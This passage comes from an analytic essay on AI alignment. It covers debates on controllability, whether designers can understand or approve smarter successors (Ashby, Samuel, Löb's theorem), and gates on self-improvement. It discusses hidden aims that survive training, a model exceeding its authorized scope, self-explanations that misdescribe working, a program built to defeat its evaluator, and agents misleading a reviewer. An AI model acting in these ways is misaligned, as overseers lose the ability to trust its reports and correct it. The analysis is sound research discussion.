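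Christiano also disputes how the dangerous abilities will arise. Yudkowsky argues that an AI can't be trained through a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology, so it would have to make a large leap from its training to such a task. Christiano expects early systems to train on smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects alongside people. Such systems could speed up research, including alignment research, well before any of them could defeat humanity. By the time superintelligence arrives, they would have made the world very different from today's.

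Christiano finds animal breeding a better analogy for training than natural selection, because breeders choose the traits they want. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and obedience would quite likely be friendly and obedient across the whole present range of human behaviour. If the most intelligent of these friendly humans carefully ran the breeding, he thinks it might keep working until far beyond current human ability, though he doesn't say that it would never break down.

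Christiano's reply is also relevant to the commenter who felt too dumb to begin. He says that society has put very little effort into alignment, and that MIRI would probably be unable to solve most of the problems that established research fields solve routinely. A small group's lack of progress is therefore poor evidence of the problem's difficulty. He concludes that people mostly don't know how hard alignment is, which counts against confident optimism too.

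Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are more optimistic, and in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023) they put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%. They argue that developers can read and change every number in a network, run it as often as they like and test it in invented situations, none of which parents can do with a child. They also expect AI to learn human values early, since children learn them within a few years. An AI that learned morality first would want to help people keep it moral as it became more capable. Each controllable generation could then help people control the next, and Belrose and Pope see no obvious point at which this would have to stop.

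In separate work, Pope argues that human evolution is not a precedent for sudden jumps in AI abilities. Brains learn much faster than natural selection changes genes, but for most of history nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Once humans could pass on large amounts of what they had learned, their abilities began to grow at the speed of learning. AI developers already train models on what earlier generations wrote, so he sees no similar loss of learning that could be fixed to produce a sudden jump. If he is right, developers have less reason to fear that many safeguards will fail at once, though AI abilities could still rise gradually past the point where developers' methods work.

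A critic of Belrose and Pope accepts that people can control weak systems but thinks this control will fail as systems reach about the human level. The critic argues that any AI able to quickly do the thinking needed to align a superhuman machine would already be superhuman, so people would have to align it first. The critic adds that both sides predicted success with today's weaker systems, so that success doesn't help decide between them.

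Like the forum essay against handing alignment research to AI, this objection treats alignment work as a single task, but people and near-human AIs might divide it up and work on it for several years. The objection is stronger if, as the threshold claim holds, some part of the work needs an insight that none of them could have or recognize.

The two sides also disagree about what training does to hidden aims. Belrose and Pope argue that a secret plan to kill people would use up parts of the network that could be doing something useful, so training would dismantle it. The critic replies that a capable AI can get a high score with almost any aim, if it understands that a high score serves that aim, so training improves its ability to score well without changing the aim. Both effects are possible in principle. Training would tend to remove a plan that greatly reduces the network's performance,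 but it would have little effect on one that barely reduces it, such as a disposition to behave well until circumstances change. Researchers have to find out by experiment which kind today's methods produce.

The optimists have the stronger argument on whether people can learn before the critical try, since people are already learning. But they have not shown that what people learn will be enough, and Christiano does not claim to have done so.

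### Two decisions in September 2026

Two companies' decisions in September 2026 seem to support opposite sides. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope it was authorized to act in. In the same month, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "low" in *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, a document about the model's testing and safety.

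OpenAI's decision shows that a leading company could build a model before it could make the model behave reliably enough to release, as one would expect if *A(h)* is below *B(h)*. But engineers in every field build prototypes that aren't ready for sale, and more training might correct the fault. The decision also supports Christiano's view, because the tests clearly revealed the fault and the company acted while it could still try again. It provides little evidence about faults that tests would miss.

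Anthropic's rating is an assessment of risk, and a model can pose a low risk without being well aligned. It might be unable to do much damage, for example, or people might be monitoring it closely enough to stop it. The company also has a commercial interest in the result, although it has published unwelcome findings about its own models.

The strength of the rating as evidence about the model's aims depends on how likely a misaligned model would be to get the same rating. Suppose that testers would give a low rating to 95% of well-aligned models and to 20% of misaligned models that can't hide their aims. A low rating then multiplies the odds that the model is well aligned, rather than misaligned in that way, by almost five. If misaligned models that can hide their aims would also get a low rating 95% of the time, the rating doesn't help distinguish them from well-aligned models.

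Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* suggests that this second possibility was not yet a serious problem when he wrote it. He says people could still understand what the models of the time were doing by reviewing it directly, though they sometimes needed help from other models because there was so much to read. He therefore thought developers had not yet met the hard version of the problem, in which a system does things too complex for its overseers to follow. If that was still true of Opus 5.5, the low rating is fairly good evidence about Opus 5.5, but weak evidence that the same methods will work on a model whose actions people can't follow.

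## Whether makers must understand what they make

The dispute over alignment rests on the assumption that people can build machines they do not understand. If they could not, *B(h)* would never exceed *U(h)*, and nobody would have to worry about machines too intelligent for their makers to understand.

An old argument for such a limit comes from René Descartes, who held in his *Meditations* (1641) that a cause must have at least as much reality as its effect. He used this to argue that God exists, since people have an idea of an infinite being and he thought nothing finite could have produced it. Applied to machines, the principle seems to mean that a designer cannot make something more intelligent than himself. Early critics objected that flies and plants come from sunshine, rain and soil, which are not alive. Descartes replied, in part, that if a fly has some perfection that these lack,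 they cannot be its total cause. The principle therefore limits a designer only if nothing else helps to make the machine what it is.

In 1843, the mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. On this view, makers must understand a task well enough to write instructions for it. That fairly describes a calculator, or any program whose makers write every rule.

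In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet argued against the runaway growth that Good had predicted. He observed that no single human brain has ever designed an intelligence greater than its own. He expected superhuman AI to come from civilization as a whole, and thought that a single AI would be no better able to design its superior than a single person is.

Turing answered an objection like Lovelace's in a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory in London. He wrote that saying a machine's intelligence only reflects its maker's is rather like giving a teacher credit for a pupil's discoveries. The teacher may be pleased with his methods, but he can't claim results he never told the pupil. He would foresee roughly what the pupil might do, but wouldn't expect to foresee the details. The report also compares an infant's cortex to an unorganized machine that suitable training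 could organize.

A teacher need not know the results of teaching in advance. But a pupil arrives with a brain that no teacher designed, so comparing a maker to a teacher doesn't show how a machine could acquire something its maker did not put in.

In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky took Chollet's argument to need the premise that once civilization has put a lot of effort into a problem, no single agent can get much further alone. Deep Blue was already a counterexample in chess, and AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in three days, was another in Go. Anyone who thinks AI design is an exception has to explain why. Yudkowsky also asked why the same reasoning wouldn't prove that people can't be much more capable than chimpanzees, since even the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets.

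This is a good answer to Chollet's prediction about AIs. In response to Chollet's observation about people, Yudkowsky was willing to suppose that people can build AI only in large groups, over a long time and with many tools. No single person has designed a modern microprocessor either, yet factories make them in huge numbers.

### Variation and selection

In *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?*, Ashby (1952) asked whether a machine could show more *design* than its designer had put into it. He excluded machines that look further ahead than their designer, though they may well beat him, because they apply his own method more times than he could. With enough time and paper, he would find the same moves.

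He argued that it could, and gave the general method in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), which the collection *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* reprints. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Solving a problem means selecting a right answer from all the possible ones.
2. Producing possible answers is easy, since any random process will do it.
3. So a machine that solves problems mainly needs a way to select.
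4. A designer can select in two stages, by choosing a test and letting the test choose the answer. The second selection can be much larger than the first.
5. So a machine can be more selective than its designer, and in that sense more intelligent.

Ashby supported the second step, which sounds absurd, with a calculation. The equation cos²*x* + sin²*x* = 1 has 13 symbols. If each could be any of 50 symbols, there are 50¹³ possible strings, or about 2⁷³, so 73 binary digits are enough to pick one out. A molecule in the air turns left or right when it hits another, and its successive turns can be read as a string of binary digits. By Ashby's calculation, the molecules in every cubic centimetre of air produce the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. They produce false equations just as readily. Ashby remarked that a child who learns mathematics produces fewer equations than before,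 because the child stops writing false ones.

For the fourth step, he imagined medieval engineers who knew about levers and pulleys. They could have argued that no machine can amplify a man's power, because none gives out more work than he puts in. Yet a stoker shovelling coal keeps a whole factory running, because his small effort releases the energy in the coal. A small selection can likewise lead to a larger one. Someone who decides to telephone a plumber called Green instead of one called Brown makes one bit of selection, a choice between two options. A secretary who then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory makes a selection of log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits.

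Ashby's own demonstration was a device called the Homeostat. It had four boxes of components that acted on one another, and four needles that were supposed to come to rest at the centre. Whenever they did not, the device switched to other settings until they did. Ashby provided about 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers, without working out which would succeed.

More generally, suppose a machine changes a system at random whenever a condition fails, and otherwise leaves it alone. If the system settles, its final state must meet the condition and so is a solution. Ashby proved this, but the proof does not guarantee that the system will settle within a human lifetime.

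He therefore spent the second half of the paper on how long the search would take. If a problem has a thousand parts with a hundred options each, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Testing one a second would take more than 10¹⁹⁹² years, and testing a million million a second would still take more than 10¹⁹⁸⁰. But if the machine can test each part separately, it needs only 100,000 tests, which take a little over a day at one a second. Many real problems lie between these two cases. A machine can also search a model instead of the real thing, and where small changes have small effects, it can try a few values and move towards the better ones.

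A mistake in Ashby's paper shows how much an estimate of search time depends on how the moves are counted. Ashby supposed that each side in a chess game has ten pieces with six possible moves each. He estimated that the next two moves by each side could be played in about 6⁴⁰ ways, which would take on the order of a billion billion years to check at a million a second. But that figure assumes that all ten pieces move at every turn, when only one does. A player therefore has about 60 choices per turn, and four turns give 60⁴, or about 13 million, possibilities, which the machine could check in 13 seconds.

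The designer still has to supply the test, and Ashby made that look easier than it is. He imagined asking a machine for a form of society with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and an income of more than £500 a year for every family. These conditions are incomplete, because a country with no people would meet all three. Unless the designers had a good model of society, the machine would also have to test even its bad proposals on real people.

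Ashby's argument is sound when the designer has a good test, and it is consistent with Descartes's principle that a cause must contain at least as much as its effect. The introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* describes the true designer of such a machine as the combination of the person who designed it and the environment that sends it information. Together they can contain as much as the machine does, even though the person alone doesn't.

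The reply to Chollet gives the example of a rule for predicting tosses of a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule estimates the chance of heads on the next toss as (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 151/227, or about two-thirds. The programmer who writes the rule doesn't need to know the bias, because the tosses reveal it. But if the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, a person soon notices the pattern, while the rule's estimate stays at about a third. A machine can therefore learn things its designer doesn't know, but the designer's limits can still restrict what it is able to learn.

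### A program that beat its author

The best-known early machine of this kind played checkers. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of machine time to play a better game than the person who wrote its program. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction and a list of board features that might matter. He did not specify how much each feature mattered, or whether it was good or bad.

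Samuel's checkers program usually looked at least three moves ahead, and up to 20 when there were captures to follow. It scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of their features, as later chess programs did. It could not search to the end of the game, because that would involve perhaps 10⁴⁰ move choices. Samuel calculated that even a machine making three choices every billionth of a second would need 10²¹ centuries.

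Samuel's checkers program learned in two ways. First, it stored positions it had met, along with the scores it had worked out by looking ahead. If a three-move search ended at a stored position whose score came from another three-move search, the program had in effect looked six moves ahead. Ashby would not have counted this, since it only deepens the search. Second, the program adjusted its weights while playing against a copy of itself that kept the old ones. This is much closer to Ashby's method, because the results of play helped to choose the weights and Samuel did not know beforehand what they would be.

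Arthur Samuel himself set one term in his checkers program so that it always treated having more pieces than its opponent as good. He noted that if he had reversed the sign of that term, the program would have tried to lose its pieces, and learning would only have made it better at doing so.

According to the introductory book *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel was a below-average checkers player, although he consulted experts when he worked on his program. Beating him was not a great feat, but the program only had to beat its author to answer Lovelace. It later won a game against a much stronger opponent.

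The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who gave cybernetics its name, thought the checkers programs had alarming implications. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common assumption that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they make, but perhaps not until long after it has finished its task, when their criticism comes too late. For example, if a bottle factory runs on a program that maximizes output, the owner may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In the notation used here, Wiener was concerned with *U(h, t)*, what people can understand by a deadline.

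He also saw how much depends on the test used to train a machine. Nobody could train a machine for nuclear war on real nuclear wars, so its makers would have to use a war game. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points even though the country did not survive.

Samuel answered in the same journal that September. In the part of his reply quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in", and that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He did not change his mind, and in comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and called these fears largely unjustified.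 He did expect computers to take over many tasks that people had thought only they could do.

This is strange to read from a man whose own program beat him, but Samuel was mainly talking about a machine's goal, and Wiener about how well people can follow what it does. Both were right about the checkers program. Samuel had put in its goal by hand, as a term he could read and reverse, but he hadn't put in the weights it ended up with and couldn't have said in advance which moves they would produce.

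### What training does today

Language model training follows Ashby's pattern, with the score as the test. This is easiest to see in the later stages, when a model may, for instance, produce many answers to a mathematical problem while a program checks which are correct. Training then makes the model more likely to use the kind of working that led to correct answers.

The first stage is more efficient than anything Ashby described. In a passage that the philosopher Copeland reprints, Turing called learning a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher. He gave the example of looking for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can count upwards from 51, reaching 81 on the 31st try, or guess at random. Turing leaned towards random guessing for learning, because an ordered search may begin with a large block that contains no solutions.

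Neither method would find good values for a hundred billion numbers. But the penalty in training changes smoothly as the numbers change, so calculus can show, for every number at once, whether raising or lowering it would reduce the penalty. This takes only about three times as much computation as running the model on the same text. Ashby recognized that smoothness would shorten a search. Following the slope gives much of the reduction he expected from testing each part separately, even though the numbers in a network depend heavily on one another.

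A defender of Samuel could argue that language models learn from human writing, so people did put in what comes out, even if no one person did. This argument has considerable merit, and it is another reason to count the total cause. It is harder to defend when a model finds, by trial and error, an answer that nobody had written down, and a program confirms it.

Samuel's claim about intentions holds up less well for language models. Their designers choose the score used in training, but that score is not part of the finished model. No single term in the model corresponds to Samuel's preference for having more pieces, so nobody can reverse the model's aims by changing one sign. Its aims, so far as it has any, are spread over the same numbers as everything else it has learned.

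Training gives a model good numbers by discarding worse ones, but this does not explain how those numbers turn a question into an answer, or why a method that suits the training examples also works on new ones. Similarly, natural selection explains why animals have eyes, but people had to study lenses and retinas to find out how eyes form an image.

### Whether there is a simple theory to find

How well people could understand an intelligence they build depends partly on how intelligence works. In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) suggest that efficient methods for general intelligence might follow from a few simple principles, as in physics, or that intelligence might be a collection of special tricks for special tasks, like the blades of a Swiss army knife. The computer scientist John McCarthy had something like the first possibility in mind when he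 said that human-level AI might take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the project coming after the breakthroughs.

If intelligence is simple in this sense, human-level AI should come from a conceptual breakthrough, with little warning, and people may be able to design machines far above the human level and show that they are safe. If it isn't, AI should arrive gradually, as a black box too complicated to prove things about or to control in advance.

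Salamon and colleagues looked at animals, computing and culture for evidence of whether intelligence is a collection of tricks or something simpler. If it is a collection of tricks, enlarging a brain should not help much, just as no simple edit to the first half of the Manhattan phone book will produce the numbers in the second half. Yet brain size correlates with intelligence among people, among rats and across species. In theory, a Python program of at most 100 lines could learn to predict any source of data that a computer can predict, if it had unlimited computing power, but this is little guide to what real computers can do. Human culture has gained both from general methods, such as the scientific method, and from particular ones, such as growing potatoes. They concluded that the evidence weakly favours the simpler possibility.

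Language models are a mixture of the two. The training method is simple and general, and larger models trained in much the same way have usually done better, which resembles the evidence about brains. But progress has relied heavily on added hardware, and the finished model is a black box. It has learned from an enormous amount of text, and much of its content, such as names, dates and irregular verbs, is as arbitrary as a phone book. So people could have a complete theory of how the model learns and still lack a short account of what it has learned.

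### Looking inside

Interpretability researchers are in some ways better placed than neuroscientists, because they can change a single value inside a network and see how the output changes. Their main difficulty is that a single unit usually responds to many unrelated things. A common remedy is to train a second network that separates the first network's activity into pieces people can recognize, such as one that becomes active whenever the text mentions a certain city.

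For very small networks, this kind of research can produce a nearly complete explanation. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a network that had learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. They found that the network turns each number into an angle and combines the angles with identities such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*. A programmer would have added the numbers and subtracted 113 when necessary.

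Large models are much harder to understand than small ones. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced part of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku works. To add 36 and 59, the model uses one path to estimate the answer's rough size and another to work out the last digit, then combines them to get 95. But when asked how it did the sum, it describes carrying the one, as people learn to do at school. So a model's explanation of its own working can be plausible but describe how someone else would do the task. The researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

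*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026), claims in its title that the contents a model can put into words form a "global workspace". The term comes from a theory of human consciousness in which many specialized processes work separately and a limited set of contents becomes available to all of them. If language models have something similar, researchers may be able to learn a good deal by monitoring it. But monitoring it would not by itself explain the processes outside the workspace, just as people can say whose face they see without knowing how they recognized it.

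Developers built all of these models before anyone had explained how they work, so makers can build a machine without understanding how it works. They still need other knowledge, such as how to keep thousands of chips working together and how much a model is likely to improve with more training.

The examples also show that *U(h)* does not depend only on how intelligent the machine is. Deep Blue's makers understood its method, even though it could beat them at chess. Nobody fully understands Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is worse than its makers at many things. The third premise of the limited-designer argument, that designers can fully understand only systems no more intelligent than they are, therefore looks like the wrong rule. How people make a machine seems to matter at least as much as its intelligence.

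### How far machines exceed their makers

In mathematics, people now seem able to build machines that they don't understand and that surpass them. FrontierMath is a set of problems from the research organization Epoch AI, and its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 97.6% in September 2026 on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The problems come from many branches of mathematics, and probably no single one of Astra's makers could do as well.

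This is superhuman performance of a limited kind. Every FrontierMath problem has a definite answer that a program can check, and Ashby's method works best on such problems. Even so, the problem setters found it hard to supply a reliable test. When Epoch AI revised FrontierMath in June 2026, it had to address errors in 42% of the problems.

People still seem to do better at research where there is no answer to check against. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. These are only two cases, and Anthropic has since released more capable models. But the agents were doing AI research, so the result bears directly on whether machines can take over from their designers.

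### Who the designer is now

Nobody designs an AI alone. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who wrote in 2010 that superhuman intelligences already exist as people working together with software and vast stores of knowledge. Naam's example was the chip maker Intel, which uses computers to design faster chips that then go into the computers that help design the next ones.

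On this account, AI that helps design AI continues an old pattern. Vinding makes a similar point about AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero. It became superhuman at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi within a day, but only after people had spent decades developing the hardware and many years developing the learning method. He expects that even if AI ended the shortage of programmers, other limits, such as energy and chip production, would soon hold back progress. Naam likewise noted that Intel's growth had slowed as the company became larger, despite the feedback.

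However, a large team does not have the sum of its members' abilities. MIRI's reply to Chollet describes a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online under the guidance of four strong players. Yudkowsky attributes this to the slowness of speech, which prevents many brains from working as one. It was only one game, and choosing a chess move is hard to divide up. Designing a chip is much easier to divide, so Intel probably gets more out of its thousands of engineers than the chess team got out of its players. Still, the slowness of speech is a reason to think that machines that exchange information faster could work together better than people do.

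AI now does some of the design work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated, using ratings made by its own models, that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. The same month, Anthropic reported in *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI.

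The two findings are compatible. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the time it used to, so the pace would rise by a factor of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. On this simple model, AI would have to eliminate the time spent on half of the work to double the pace. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it does not lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time and experiments have to wait for chips.

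Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet includes two guesses about such bottlenecks. If AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, he suggested, progress might go only 50 times faster. If they instead had computers a thousand times as fast, he suggested, it would go at most about five times faster. In the simple model, a 50-fold gain means that thinking takes up about 98% of the time, so faster computers would save very little. But he also expected the faster-thinking researchers to choose smaller experiments that needed less computing, and the simple model leaves out this kind of adjustment to whatever is scarce.

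As AI does more of the design, the second premise of the limited-designer argument becomes less accurate, because the designers no longer have only human intelligence. People may also lose some of the understanding they still have. Today, a laboratory's staff cannot fully explain a model, but they can explain how they trained it, because they made the choices themselves. If models make more of those choices, the staff will be able to explain the training only by studying what the models did.

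## Whether a designer can approve a successor it cannot predict

A laboratory's staff have to decide whether to run a model even if they can't explain it. If that model designs another, either the staff or the model will have to decide whether to accept the new one. In both cases, whoever decides can't predict exactly what the model they are approving will do.

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he tried to write about a human with artificially increased intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the attempt with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else", according to a passage by Vinge quoted in *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states the general point that a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in a domain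 too complicated for perfect play.

Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play at least as well by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not predict its moves. This argument doesn't apply to a game as simple as tic-tac-toe, because a person who already knows perfect play has nothing to learn from a more intelligent opponent.

A reader of Arbital's page objected that people could work through Deep Blue's program by hand and get every move right. They could, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At a minute per position, one second of its search would take a person about 380 years. The principle is therefore about what people can predict unaided and in time.

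Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win, and could expect it to succeed. Arbital illustrates the difference between predicting moves and predicting the outcome with an imaginary chess machine, RandomBlue. Before each move, the person playing against it estimates how likely Deep Blue would be to choose each legal move, and RandomBlue picks at random with those probabilities. Her predictions for the next move are therefore the same for both machines, but she should expect the game to go differently. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she should expect to do worse, because it has probably found something better than the moves she considered. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it is probably a blunder.

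People can be confident about the outcome of a machine's actions with little idea what those actions will be, but only if they know the machine's aim. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its aim themselves, but the makers of a language model did not write the model's. Arbital notes that people could recognize an alien machine as well designed, by its superconducting cables, for example, without knowing what it was for. They would know that its designers were highly intelligent, but not whether the machine was safe to switch on.

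### Löb's theorem

A designer can't check a more intelligent successor's actions one at a time, so the designer has to approve them in general. Deep Blue's programmers did this by relying on what the LessWrong entry *Vingean reflection* calls a "well-justified but abstract belief" that the program was trying to win. In the 2015 paper *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares asked how an agent could reason reliably about far more intelligent future versions of itself.

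Researchers at MIRI studied this question with idealized agents that act only on mathematical proofs. Practical AI systems don't work this way, but the researchers hoped an idealized account would show what practical systems approximate. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, give the example of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. Nobody could build that player, but practical chess programs could be understood as approximations of it.

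Suppose a designer reasons in a formal system *T*, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The notation □*φ* means "*T* proves *φ*". The designer takes an action only if *T* proves that the action will achieve some goal *G*. It considers building a successor that also reasons in *T* and follows the same rule for acting.

1. The designer knows that the successor will take an action *b* only if *T* proves that *b* achieves *G*.
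2. The designer doesn't know which *b* the successor will choose, so it can't look at the proof.
3. To conclude that the action will achieve *G*, it has to rely on a general principle: whatever *T* proves is true, or □*φ* → *φ* for every *φ*.
4. Since the designer acts only on proofs, *T* itself has to prove this principle.
5. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, holds that if *T* proves □*φ* → *φ*, then *T* already proves *φ*.
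6. Let *φ* be the statement 0 = 1. If *T* proves the general principle, it also proves that 0 = 1.

A consistent *T* therefore can't prove the principle, so the designer can't approve the successor. Restricting the principle to statements of the form "*b* achieves *G*" doesn't help, because if *T* proved the restricted principle, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that every action achieves *G*, including disastrous ones.

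Löb's theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves □*φ* → *φ*, and add "*φ* is false" to *T* as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves that *T* does not prove *φ*, which is the same as proving that the new axiom does not contradict *T*. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it is inconsistent. Since adding "*φ* is false" to *T* produces a contradiction, *T* proves *φ*. Gödel's result is in turn the special case of Löb's in which *φ* is a contradiction, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out.

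*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system can prove that any proof it has of a statement would be correct only if it can already prove the statement. This doesn't help a designer who builds a successor to find answers the designer doesn't have. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) contrasts delegation with relying on a single judgement someone else has already made. A designer who delegates has to affirm in advance every judgement the successor might make, but can't affirm the soundness of its own reasoning.

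Other kinds of formal agent have the same problem. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers use logics of knowledge and belief to model rational agents. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of this kind become inconsistent once agents can reason about themselves, and offers two replacements that avoid the problem.

Löb's theorem can also produce trust. *Math for AI safety* describes programs that can read each other's code and choose whether to cooperate. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that both cooperate. The same mechanism can be harmful. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency*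 (2025) warns that a policy that relies on its own verification can endorse a risky claim that becomes true only because the policy endorses it. For example, a warning that a bank is about to fail could come true if publishing it starts a run on the bank.

### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest workaround is to give the successor a weaker formal system. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the principle that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, let *T*₂ be *T*₁ plus the same principle about *T*₁, and so on. A designer that reasons in *T*₅ can approve a successor that reasons in *T*₄, which can approve one that reasons in *T*₃. After five successors, the chain reaches *T*₀ and stops. Each successor is also a weaker reasoner than its designer, whereas self-improvement requires a stronger one.

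Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, looked for agents that "tile", meaning that they would approve highly similar successors. They gave two constructions in which the chain of successors never ends, every agent can justify the next by proof, and no agent's reasoning falls below a level fixed at the start. One approach of this kind leaves the number of remaining steps unspecified, so no agent can show that the count has run out. *Paradoxes of rational agency* proposes a different compromise, in which the successor may think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

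These solutions have drawbacks. An agent that trusts its successors too readily can fall into what *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day. Each day it reasons that its successor will press the button tomorrow or arrange for someone else to do so, so it doesn't press it. Every successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. *Embedded Agency* adds that the results so far cover only limited kinds of decision-making, such as aiming for a good enough outcome instead of the best one.

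Replacing proof with probability avoids more of the difficulty. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published *Logical Induction*, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. It treats the probabilities as market prices and adjusts them so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from a limited stake. A reasoner using this method comes to trust its later opinions. If it learns that it will one day give a statement a probability of at least 90%, it gives it roughly that probability now. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because nothing has been proved. But the method is far too slow to use, and it deals with trusting beliefs, not choosing what to build. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that a reasoner that weighs heuristic arguments might also be able to trust itself, but nobody yet has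 a clear account of how such a reasoner would work.

People already rely on something like this. A student entering medical school expects to make better medical decisions in ten years, though they can't predict those decisions or prove them correct. Löb's theorem rules out one kind of certainty for agents that require it, but it doesn't show that designers can't have justified confidence in a successor. However, the student has seen many people go through medical school, while the designer of the first machine of its kind has no comparable record.

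If an AI finds it as hard as people do to control a more powerful AI, it might decide not to build one. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that this could happen under certain ways of organizing self-improvement, because the AI would face the same control problem as its makers. This is a reason to doubt that runaway self-improvement is inevitable, but it isn't very reassuring, because most of the people who face that problem now have continued to build AI.

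### Automatic checks on self-improvement

A system that improves itself is likely to have an automatic gate, such as a set of tests or a second model, to check each proposed change. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no gate can meet three requirements at once for every possible program: always give an answer, never accept a change that is not a real improvement, and never reject one that is.

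The proof builds a program that defeats the gate. Suppose an agent scores 1 if it outputs 1 and 0 otherwise, and the present agent scores 0. A proposed replacement contains a copy of the gate and runs that copy on its own code. The replacement outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it, so the gate either accepts a replacement that is no improvement or rejects one that is.

Letting the gate use random coin tosses doesn't help, even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time, because a computer could work through every sequence of tosses and turn it into a gate that makes no mistakes. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the defeating program harder to write, but that program still exists. Moser and colleagues see the construction as a formal version of a system learning to satisfy its evaluator instead of doing the task. Some agents in the August 2026 experiment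 on alignment research tried to mislead their reviewer in a cruder way.

A time limit defeats this trick. If the gate tests only a program's first *T* steps and is given only a fixed number of proposals, it can run them all. A program that ran the gate inside itself would take longer than *T* steps, so it would score 0. But the guarantee then applies only to the limited test, and Moser and colleagues show that relying on such a test can go badly wrong even without any trickery.

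An agent might solve all ten tasks in a test, but too slowly for the time limit. It scores 0, though its true score, which counts slow solutions, is 10. The next agent solves one task quickly and eight slowly, and fails one, so its test score rises to 1 while its true score falls to 9. After five such updates, the agent solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five. The gate has recorded an improvement at every update, but the true score has halved. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

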